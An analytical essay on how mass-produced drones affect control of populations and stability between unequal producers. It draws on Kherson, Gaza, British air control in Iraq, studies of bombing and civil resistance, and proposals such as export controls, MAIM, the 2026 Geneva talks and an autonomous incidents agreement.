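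*They are hunting us* (2025), by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, draws on interviews with 91 people and more than 300 videos, 124 of which the commission geolocated. Its *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025), published that October, draws on interviews with 226 people and more than 500 videos, 247 of them geolocated. Telegram channels linked to Russian units had posted many of the videos, often with threats or jokes. The footage is strong evidence of intent because it shows what the pilot could see before attacking.

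Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts of Kherson region between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. By October 2025, local authorities put the toll since July 2024 at more than 200 killed and 2,000 injured along 300 kilometres of the river. *Deadly Drones* (2025), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, reports 3,030 civilian casualties from short-range drones across Ukraine up to the end of April 2025. The attacks have since become deadlier. Short-range drones killed 89 civilians in June 2026, according to UN News (2026), and 68 in October, according to the mission's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

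In May 2025, the Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity and the war crime of attacking civilians, and that their primary purpose was to spread terror. It thought the attacks might also amount to forcible transfer, the crime of driving people from where they live, and in October it concluded that they did. Units under a single command had used the same methods for more than a year, and the Telegram channels repeatedly told residents to leave.

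Russia denies targeting civilians, according to Antena 3's *Te duci la culcare fără să știi dacă vei fi ucis*. By September 2026, Russia had ignored 41 requests from the Commission, according to Pitsuriak and Kovalenko's *UN*. The Commission also tried to investigate Russian claims that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in occupied areas, but it had no access and found no eyewitnesses. Its findings are therefore strong evidence of what Russian pilots did, but they cannot be used to compare the two armies.

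### Who left Kherson and who stayed?

The population of Antonivka, a riverside suburb, fell from 4,570 to 2,300 between May and December 2024. In roughly the same months, drones killed at least 30 people in Kherson and injured 483. About 75 people left Antonivka for each of those deaths. Russian shelling also drove people out, but many former residents told investigators that drones were the deciding factor.

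Drones can empty a place without killing many of its residents, partly by making it impossible to keep the place habitable. They attacked shops, buses, fire engines and water pumps. One repaired ambulance lasted 12 days before a drone hit it again. A man in the neighbouring Dnipropetrovsk region told the Commission that drones arrived within 15 to 20 minutes if they spotted repair work.

About 65,000 people still lived in Kherson in November 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *About 65,000 people remain in Kherson*. The city's population decline spans the whole war, including the Russian occupation and years of shelling, so drones explain only part of it. Many of those who stayed near the river were old, had difficulty moving, could not afford to leave or were caring for relatives. Others seem to have stayed by choice. In *'This Is My Home'*, Kushnir (2026) filmed residents who remained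 after attacks had hit their homes. The region's Ukrainian governor urged families and elderly people to leave in August 2026, according to Arab News' *Kherson residents urged to flee as Russian attacks intensify*.

A demand that people leave is unusually easy to enforce from the air, because a pilot can see whether a street is empty. The attacks gave residents a strong reason to go, since they could not make themselves safe by staying quietly at home and obeying the attacker. One woman said she could not hang her laundry outside because it would show that somebody lived there.

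Russia was not trying to tax these people or put them to work, so Kherson cannot show that drones would have failed at either.

### How does Russia control the land it occupies?

Russia relies on officials, police, courts and schools in the parts of Ukraine that it holds. The UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2026) examines 72 trials of Ukrainians. Of these, 69 had ended in convictions and three were continuing. Investigators in these cases used torture to obtain confessions, and the courts passed sentences of eight years to life.

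Officials have also expelled people they considered disloyal. In Zaporizhzhia region in 2022 and 2023, security officers arrested residents, searched their homes and took them to a checkpoint, where an officer read out an expulsion order. The residents then had to walk 10 to 15 kilometres through a mined combat zone to reach Ukrainian lines. In 2024 and 2025, Russian authorities drove others to the Georgian border instead.

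Russia plans to build more than seven million small drones a year, yet it still uses people for all this work. Drones cannot interrogate a suspect or teach a school class. Russia might well automate more of the work if its machines could do it, so its present methods are weak evidence of what better machines could do.

Drones can also help trap people. In October 2026, about 2,000 people remained in Oleshky, a Russian-occupied town across the river from Kherson, without food supplies, medical care or reliable electricity, according to The Insider's *Ceasefire takes effect in Russian-occupied Oleshky ahead of planned civilian evacuation* (2026). Mediafax's *Ucraina și Rusia au stabilit un calendar de încetare a focului* reports that, according to Ukraine's foreign minister, the Russians had mined the roads out of town and attack drones were monitoring those roads. Ukraine and Russia had to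 agree on a local ceasefire before mine-clearing teams and aid could go in.

### Gaza and the West Bank

Israel has flown surveillance drones over Gaza for years, and residents call them *zanana*, after their buzzing. During the war that began in October 2023, its troops also used small armed quadcopters. In *'Like a video game'* (2025), an investigation by the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, seven Israeli soldiers and officers said that troops had dropped grenades from commercial drones on Palestinians, including unarmed civilians, to make them leave certain areas or stop them from returning. If they are right, Israel used the drones much as Russia did in Kherson.

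Nizam Mamode, a British surgeon who had worked in Gaza, told a parliamentary committee in November 2024 that children had described drones descending after a bombing and shooting them. Israel denies deliberately attacking civilians and blames Hamas for fighting among them. The accounts of soldiers and patients are serious evidence that such attacks happened, but weaker evidence of how often, because Israel kept foreign journalists from working independently in Gaza and most of the soldiers spoke anonymously.

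The disputes also cover software that identifies people as targets. In *'Lavender'* (2024), the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that an Israeli AI system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. His sources, six intelligence officers, said they often approved a target in about 20 seconds, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. They said the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that it did not use AI to identify terrorists.

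According to the officers, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Even correct identifications would not have made the attacks selective, because a bomb dropped on a junior militant's home could kill his family and neighbours. Accurate identification protects other people only if the attacker also chooses a weapon and a time that spare them.

The war displaced about nine in ten Gazans, many of them several times. Even so, armed Hamas police returned to the streets within days of the ceasefire in October 2025. This shows that an armed organisation can survive two years of bombing and constant surveillance well enough to retake the streets when troops leave. The war was not a test of governing Gaza from the air, because Israel was trying to destroy Hamas.

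The West Bank is a better example of lasting control, and Israel uses many soldiers there. In *'All My Dreams Have Been Erased'* (2025), Human Rights Watch reports that Israeli forces drove about 32,000 people out of three refugee camps early that year. Drones with loudspeakers ordered residents to leave, while soldiers went from house to house and bulldozers later demolished homes. Human Rights Watch considers the expulsions war crimes and crimes against humanity. Israel says it was fighting armed groups based in the camps.

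Israel also uses checkpoints, permits, informers and cooperation with the Palestinian Authority's police. In Hebron, it has added face-recognition cameras and a remotely controlled turret that can fire tear gas and stun grenades. These machines may let fewer soldiers watch more people, but soldiers still make arrests and people still decide who gets a permit.

### British air control in Iraq

In 1920, Britain needed tens of thousands of troops to suppress a revolt in Iraq, which it had taken from the Ottoman Empire. To save money, it put the Royal Air Force in charge of the country's security in October 1922, with eight squadrons. This policy became known as air control.

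An official would demand that a tribe pay a tax or hand over wanted men. If it refused, aircraft dropped warnings and then bombed its villages, crops and animals until it gave in. RAF officers later described the method as an "inverted blockade", because it kept people out of their homes and fields instead of shutting them in. This was coercion in Schelling's sense, because a tribe could expect the bombing to stop if it accepted the terms.

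Air control was much cheaper than a large garrison, and the monarchy that Britain had installed was still in power when Iraq became independent in 1932. But James Corum argues in *The Myth of Air Control* (2000) that the RAF exaggerated what aircraft had achieved alone. Britain also had armoured cars, locally recruited troops and a new Iraqi army. In the north, the RAF repeatedly bombed Sulaymaniyah, the base of the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud, but ground troops had to occupy the town in 1924, and he did not finally surrender until 1931.

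Pilots also needed people on the ground to tell them whom to bomb. Priya Satia describes in *The Defense of Inhumanity* (2006) how intelligence officers living in the districts supplied this information, but aircrews still got lost or attacked the wrong people. Lionel Charlton, a senior RAF staff officer in Iraq, resigned in protest after visiting a hospital full of bombing victims, but the bombing continued.

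Iraq is the best historical case for the claim that machines can help rule people. But Britain asked little of the tribes there, and sheikhs collected much of what it did ask for. An occupier trying to run a modern city would need far more cooperation.

### Does bombing make people give in?

Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) examines 33 coercive air campaigns between 1917 and 1991. Pape concludes that bombing works when it persuades a government that its military plans will fail, and that punishing civilians almost never works. He argues that Japan surrendered in 1945 mainly because its leaders lost hope of defeating an invasion, although American bombers had already burned dozens of its cities. Some historians give the atomic bombs more weight.

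Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power supply fit the pattern so far, as Ukraine has not accepted Russia's terms. In the winter of 2025–26, millions of people went without heat, electricity or water for long periods while temperatures fell to −21 °C, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN Commission of Inquiry*. The Commission found in October 2026 that these attacks, too, were crimes against humanity.

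Most of the governments in Pape's cases still had armies. A population that has lost its army has fewer ways to resist, and some governments without a usable defence have given in to the threat of bombing alone. In March 1939, President Emil Hácha of Czechoslovakia accepted German occupation after Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague.

Evidence from Vietnam deals more directly with control of a population. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), by the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin, uses a quirk in how the United States chose which South Vietnamese hamlets to bomb. A computer turned the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score, then rounded the score to a letter grade. Planners bombed hamlets with worse grades more often. Hamlets scoring 2.49 and 2.51 would have been almost equally secure but received different grades, so comparing hamlets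 on either side of such a threshold comes close to a random experiment.

Dell and Querubin found that bombing in South Vietnam increased the insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government and made people less active in non-communist civic groups. They also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two American commands, the Army, which relied more on firepower, and the Marines, who put more effort into winning over villagers. Hamlets on the Army's side had more insurgent attacks, and their residents had worse opinions of the American and South Vietnamese governments. This comparison is weaker evidence than the bombing result, because the two areas could have differed in other ways.

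Ground vehicles can also distance an army from the people it is trying to control. *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, examines 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and finds that governments with more vehicles per soldier were more likely to lose. Lyall and Wilson argue that troops who travel in vehicles talk to fewer residents and so learn less about who the insurgents are. Their comparison of two American divisions in Iraq in 2003–04, one of which depended more on armoured vehicles, supports this argument.

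This finding should worry an occupier that plans to replace foot patrols with machines, but it may not apply to drones. Tanks and trucks are poor at gathering information, while drones carry cameras and can intercept phone signals. Almost all the wars in the study also took place before armed drones were common.

American drone strikes in Pakistan are the best evidence for the other side. In *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi analysed strikes and militant attacks between 2007 and 2011. They found that strikes were associated with fewer and less deadly militant attacks, and with fewer attacks on tribal elders. Militants had killed many elders to take over their communities, and precise strikes may have made this harder.

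Johnston and Sarbahi could not test whether the strikes helped militants recruit. The strikes also did not put anyone in charge of the area. In 2014, after a decade of American strikes, Pakistan's army launched a large ground offensive in North Waziristan. Killing enough militants to disrupt a group is a much narrower task than governing the people it hides among.

### Can unarmed people resist machines?

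In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns may have succeeded more often because they formed where governments were already weak. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to allow for this statistically, but no statistical method can rule it out.

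Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan argue that nonviolent campaigns do better mainly because more people can join. A large movement is more likely to include relatives and friends of soldiers and police, who then become less willing to attack it. In the Philippines in 1986, huge crowds gathered around two military camps where rebel officers had taken refuge. President Ferdinand Marcos's government sent a helicopter unit against the rebels, but its crews landed and joined them, and Marcos fled the next day. If the helicopters had been autonomous, there would have been no crews for the movement to win over.

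Using human crews does not reliably protect civilians either. Russian pilots have attacked civilians in Kherson for more than two years, and some of their units have publicized the attacks. The Commission also interviewed 85 deserters from the Russian forces, most of whom described commanders using violence against soldiers. Punishments for refusing to join near-suicidal assaults included beatings and shootings. An army can therefore suppress a good deal of refusal without replacing soldiers with machines.

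A large movement can also win by refusing to work. In Germany in 1920, soldiers and right-wing politicians seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch. The elected government fled, but workers went on strike and many civil servants ignored the new rulers' orders. The putsch collapsed within days, although the troops holding the capital had not changed sides. Strikes could still work against a ruler with automated security forces, provided the ruler needed the strikers' work.

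Nonviolent campaigns were becoming less successful before autonomous weapons arrived. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that fewer than 34 percent of campaigns since 2010 had succeeded. Possible reasons include smaller movements, too much reliance on street protests and governments' growing skill at digital surveillance. Automated forces would add to these problems. Drones can easily find a crowd in a square, so movements might do better with strikes and boycotts that keep people at home.

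### Are persistent drones different from bombers?

These cases suggest that air power can terrorise and displace people more easily than it can govern them. But the strongest evidence against bombing's effectiveness comes from aircraft that bombed whole villages and flew on. A drone can follow one person for an hour and wait until nobody else is nearby. A fleet of drones could watch the same streets every day, which neither the RAF in Iraq nor the US Air Force in Vietnam could do.

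That difference matters most for rules that a camera can check. Drones could enforce a curfew, close a road or keep people out of a district. To keep one piloted drone over each of 1,000 junctions day and night, an occupier would need 3,000 pilots, each flying eight hours a day, and software could replace almost all of them.

Kherson shows why better aim may not make violence more selective. The pilots could tell a woman gardening from a soldier, and the Commission found that they attacked civilians deliberately. An occupier that wanted obedience could use the same machines but warn people and spare those who complied. The Iraqi tribes often gave in on such terms, and the results from Pakistan suggest that precise attacks can weaken an armed group. No one has yet tested whether constant surveillance and punishment of individuals could keep a hostile city paying taxes and running its services.

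So far, drones' control over people has also depended on being able to see them. Kherson's residents learned to travel on cloudy days, stay under trees and hang nets over streets. Those measures hide them from cameras but make normal life almost impossible, which suits an attacker that wants the city empty. An occupier that wanted taxes and working factories would need people to come outside.

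## What could keep the peace between unequal producers?

A slower producer's best protection is probably to make itself hard to defeat, because this doesn't require its rival to make or keep any promises. Agreements could make incidents less dangerous, but nobody has shown how to verify a limit on the number of small drones, and the decision governments reached in Geneva in November 2026 does not set one.

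A remedy can narrow the gap in output, reduce the fear it causes, or limit the damage if deterrence fails. Some help in one way and do harm in another. For example, refusing to sell motors to a rival slows its factories but may also convince the rival that war is coming.

### Becoming harder to defeat

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advances in AI instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The same approach suits a country that cannot match its rival's drone output, because stopping an invasion does not require as many weapons as the invader has.

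The number of drones a defending country should store depends on how quickly it can raise production. Suppose stopping an invasion takes 100,000 drones a month, and the country's factories build 20,000 a month in peacetime. If they need ten months to raise output steadily to 100,000, the country needs a stock of 400,000 drones to cover the shortfall. If they can do it in five months, it needs 200,000. Since finished drones soon go out of date, the country could store motors and explosives, which age more slowly, and buy radios and computers as it needs them.

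Spreading production over many sites gives a rival less to gain from striking first. A single successful strike stops production if one plant makes all of a country's motors, but if ten plants share the work and each is struck once with an even chance of success, half the output survives on average. Smaller plants cost more to run, though, and dispersal achieves little if they all depend on the same magnet supplier. Interceptors that cost less than the drones they stop also help the side that produces less quickly, but mainly against slow drones.

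Allies can pool their production. It is cheaper in peacetime for each ally to specialise in one part, but safer for each to build complete drones. Suppose five allies each make one essential part, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of keeping its parts for itself in a crisis. The chance that all five deliver, so that any drones can be built, is only 59 percent. If each ally builds complete drones instead, the group can expect 90 percent of its planned output. Neither arrangement helps much if the enemy can blockade the country that needs the drones.

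Stockpiling weapons for defence could frighten a rival, who may think they are meant for attack. Short-range drones and interceptors spread along a coast are less threatening than drones that can fly 850 kilometres. A country that wants to be safe without starting an arms race therefore has good reason to spend most of its money on the shorter-range weapons.

### Denying a rival parts

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But in January 2026 it began considering sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful model, case by case. Since April 2025, China has required licences to export several rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them. The resulting shortage shut a Ford factory in Chicago for a week that May. China announced much wider controls in October 2025, then suspended them for a year after the two governments agreed a trade truce.

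American controls mainly affect the quality of China's AI, which in turn affects the design of its drones and, eventually, of any robot factories. Only a few companies make the chips for large data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking these chips much as governments track enriched uranium, using built-in software that reports their location. The main aim is to keep the chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. The computer inside a drone is much harder to control because it is cheap and has many civilian uses. American components still reach Russian drone factories despite sanctions.

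A ban on magnets or motors would reduce output more directly, but it could also provoke a war. Suppose a country has enough imported motors for six months of drone production and would need three years to build its own motor plants. After a ban, its leaders would know that production would stop in six months and not resume for another two and a half years. Such a sudden decline gives a state a motive for preventive war.

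Japan faced a similar deadline in 1941. After its troops moved into southern Indochina in July, the United States froze its assets, which soon cut off its oil. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had perhaps two years' supply in reserve. Its leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and they attacked Pearl Harbor in December to keep the American fleet from interfering. Japan had already been fighting in China for four years, so its ambitions predated the embargo, but the embargo gave its leaders a reason to act quickly.

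A supplier's threat to stop sales is most useful while sales continue. Once the supplier stops them, the buyer has less to lose and more reason to build its own industry, as Skydio did after China cut off its batteries. Mutual dependence may be more stable. In 2025, China could stop American factories and the United States could withhold chips, which gave both governments a reason to agree to a truce.

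### Can the stronger side prove that it will hold back?

The faster producer can try to reduce its rival's fear without giving up its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A country with a large lead in drones would face much the same problem, because it could break its promises once its rival was too weak to retaliate.

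In one model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The rival can attack now or wait and risk being conquered later. Suppose, for illustration, that each side would lose 20 units in a war now, and that the rival would lose 100 if conquered later. The rival does better by attacking if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the leading state is aggressive.

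The leader cannot reassure its rival just by spending money to look peaceful. Suppose conquest is worth 100 to an aggressive leader, and scrapping weapons worth 30 would calm its rival. It would scrap them, because it would still gain 70 from the later conquest. Since a peaceful leader and an aggressive one would both make this gesture, the rival cannot use it to tell them apart. A penalty for breaking a promise not to attack can work, but only if it is at least as large as the gain from conquest, which is 100 in this example.

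Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty to keep the peace. Patell and Guest point out that a penalty that seems large today may seem trivial once a country has become far richer and stronger. Governments also change, and even the same leaders may become more aggressive when conquest looks easy.

Patell and Guest also suggest ways to create larger penalties or make an attack harder. Escrow and active shields are speculative, but the United States could start on legal limits in the near future:

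- **Escrow.** The leader could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. It could use them remotely but would lose them if it attacked. A drone producer might do the same with some of its motor plants. The weakness is that an aggressor might seize them back by force.
- **Active shields.** These are weapons that cannot be used for a first strike. Software could keep them locked until an enemy attacked, but both sides would try to fool it. A rule that disables a drone outside its own country's borders is simpler, since the drone only has to know where it is.
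- **Legal limits.** Congress could require the president to consult it before an attack. The wording would need care, because a 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A two-day attack by machines might not count.

A country could secretly rewrite its drones' software, so a short range is a more convincing limit than a digital border. An interceptor that can fly only 40 kilometres cannot cross the Taiwan Strait on its own, whatever software it runs. A ship could still carry it closer, and a rival would also want to know how many long-range weapons the country had kept.

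Restraint can keep the peace without removing all doubt. In the example, peace holds if these measures reduce the rival's estimate of the danger from 30 percent to 15 percent. Patell and Guest think an uncertain rival is more realistic than one that is sure it faces conquest. A lead in drones would usually be worth less than the overwhelming advantage they consider, especially against a nuclear power, so a smaller penalty might be enough.

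### Would threats of sabotage keep the balance?

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on threats instead. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate others through AI must expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. Rivals would start with spying and secret sabotage, and could move on to open cyberattacks, air strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

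They argue that this kind of deterrence already exists, because large data centres are easy to attack and burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground. To keep sabotage from leading to war, they want governments to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. AI inspectors could examine a site's code and report only whether it followed the rules, which would protect commercial and military secrets.

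Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized the MAIM proposal within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr develops the criticism in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either the United States or China could carry out the threatened attack, and argues that a state that reached superintelligence quickly enough could block it, which gives both sides a reason to hurry. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first, while peace during the Cold War depended on neither being able to win by doing so.

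AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that a rival's progress is harder to observe than MAIM's supporters acknowledge. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of making a bid for dominance this year, and that intelligence agencies would detect a real bid 90 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there was none. An alarm would then have only a 32 percent chance of being correct, so about two-thirds of attacks launched in response to alarms would hit a rival that had made no bid.

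MAIM is a plan for stopping AI projects and would probably work less well against drone production. Sabotage might ruin a critical training run, but a lead in drones comes from many factories and years of investment. A saboteur would have to attack again after every repair, and the victim would have good reason to treat repeated attacks on its industry as the start of a war.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI industries, while each improves its intelligence gathering and its ability to recover from an attack. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. A similar promise could cover civilian electronics factories. It would be easy to break, but it would demand little of either country, and breaking it would give other countries a clear warning.

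### What did governments agree in Geneva?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive injury or harm civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). They did not decide whether the accord would be legally binding. The United States had proposed five years of talks about optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

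The talks will build on a report that the convention's Group of Governmental Experts adopted on 4 September. At a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the report includes a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a statement that the laws of war apply to them, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on risk and accountability. Nothing he listed would limit how many weapons a state can build.

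Rules on use and limits on numbers address different dangers. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A country with 10 million drones could obey both rules and still destroy the army of a neighbour with 100,000.

The rules might not apply to most drones. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The experts revised their text before September, but any similar definition would exclude drones whose pilots choose the targets, and most of the drones Russia and Ukraine produce are of that kind.

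Rules on use could still make a crisis less dangerous. If a person had to approve an attack, two swarms would be less likely to start a battle over a software error. But governments disagree about what human control requires. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through major changes at the last minute.

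Campaigners wanted much more from the November conference. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules, and the ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had not agreed to start negotiating immediately.

The UN General Assembly has paid more attention to strategic stability. In December 2024, it adopted a resolution, by 166 votes to 3, that warned of an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) notes that the resolution set up informal consultations but no treaty negotiations, mainly because a few states, notably the United States, opposed them. The Assembly does not need consensus, so it could start negotiations despite such objections. But a treaty without the largest drone producers would do little about the gap between them and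 everyone else.

### How did the Washington Naval Treaty limit unequal producers?

Unequal producers have agreed to limit numbers before. After the First World War, the United States could have built more battleships than Britain or Japan, but Congress was reluctant to pay for them. In February 1922, five countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which set the following limits on their battleships and battlecruisers.

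| Country | Total tonnage allowed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The treaty did not provide for inspectors, but these ships were easy to count. A battleship was about 200 metres long and took around three years to build in a dockyard that foreign diplomats could watch. The five countries agreed on how to measure a ship's weight and promised to report each new ship. They also promised not to prepare merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by strengthening their decks for smaller guns.

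Japan accepted the ratio partly because of geography. Many Japanese naval planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be 50 percent stronger than the defending one, so they wanted 70 percent of American tonnage, which would have left the United States 43 percent stronger. At 60 percent, the United States was 67 percent stronger, but Japan accepted this in return for a promise that the United States and Britain would build no new bases or fortifications in much of the western Pacific. A slower drone producer might also accept a lower limit if its rival kept its weapons far from the border.

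The Washington Naval Treaty slowed the race in battleships for more than a decade, but it did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies built more cruisers until a second treaty limited them in 1930. Some later ships were also heavier than their governments admitted. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired two years later.

### Could inspectors count drones?

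Small drones are much easier to hide than battleships. A million of them, each in a box measuring 30 by 30 by 15 centimetres, would fit in a warehouse 50 metres long, 27 metres wide and 10 metres high. A country could also obey a limit on armed drones while its civilian factories built 500,000 camera drones a month, then convert those factories when war began.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that earlier treaties relied on physical measurements that independent experts could check. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. American inspectors also stood outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked vehicles large enough to carry a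 banned missile. Checking only large vehicles would be less useful for FPV drones, because an ordinary van can carry hundreds of them.

Software is even harder to verify. An inspector might find that a drone needs a pilot's approval to attack, but its owner could install a fully autonomous program that night. Fujimoto and Benz say no accepted test can reveal an AI system's harmful behaviour in advance the way a neutron detector reveals a warhead.

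A limit on long-range drones would be more practical than one on small drones. Long-range drones are several metres long, they need larger engines, and fewer factories make them. Governments could declare their monthly output and let inspectors count engines at the main plants. Such a treaty would not narrow the gap in small-drone production, but it would cover the weapons that can most easily reach cities, factories and bomber bases. It would also have to deal with civilian cargo drones, which a country could fit with explosives.

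### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Confidence-building measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits on weapons. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, which makes these measures a more realistic first step. Horowitz and Scharre have proposed an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

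Under the 1972 agreement, captains promised not to stage mock attacks on each other's ships and to signal before dangerous manoeuvres. Officers from the two navies met every year to go over what had gone wrong. Neither side had to reduce its fleet or reveal how its weapons worked.

A version for drones could require armed patrols to stay 50 kilometres from the other side's forces. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour would take 20 minutes to cross that gap, which would give officers time to call each other. The agreement could also require drones to broadcast their identity by radio in peacetime, and require governments to report any that went out of control. Both sides could detect many violations with ordinary radar, so they would not have to open their factories to inspectors.

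Such an agreement would do little to prevent deliberate provocation. In 1988, Soviet warships rammed two American ships in the Black Sea despite the 1972 agreement, because the two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there. A country with thousands of spare drones might break the rules often and blame faulty software. Regular meetings would at least let its rival challenge that explanation if the same fault kept recurring.

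### Which remedies work together?

The table compares the likely effects of each remedy if governments carry it out reasonably well.

| Remedy | Gap in output | Fear of attack | Damage if deterrence fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks, dispersal and defences | Little change | Lower, if the weapons are short-range | Lower |
| Allied production | Narrower | Lower for the slower producer | Lower |
| Export controls | Narrower for some years | Higher, especially after a sudden ban | Little change |
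| Restraint by the stronger side | No change | Lower, if believable | Little change |
| Threatened sabotage | Narrower for a time | Higher | Possibly higher |
| Rules on use | No change | Slightly lower | Lower for civilians |
| Limits on numbers | Fixed or narrower | Lower, if inspectors can check | Lower |
| Incidents agreement | No change | Lower in a crisis | Little change |

Some of these remedies undermine others. Dispersing factories protects them from bombers but makes them harder to inspect. A government that sabotages its rival's industry will struggle to convince that rival it is sincere about an incidents agreement, and a sudden ban on parts could undo years of reassurance.

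The best combination of remedies is short-range defences for the slower producer, visible limits on the faster producer's long-range weapons and an incidents agreement between them. The slower producer will probably want its defences in place first, because inspections could show a rival where to strike. The faster producer has a reason to allow this, since a rival that can survive a surprise attack is less likely to launch one.
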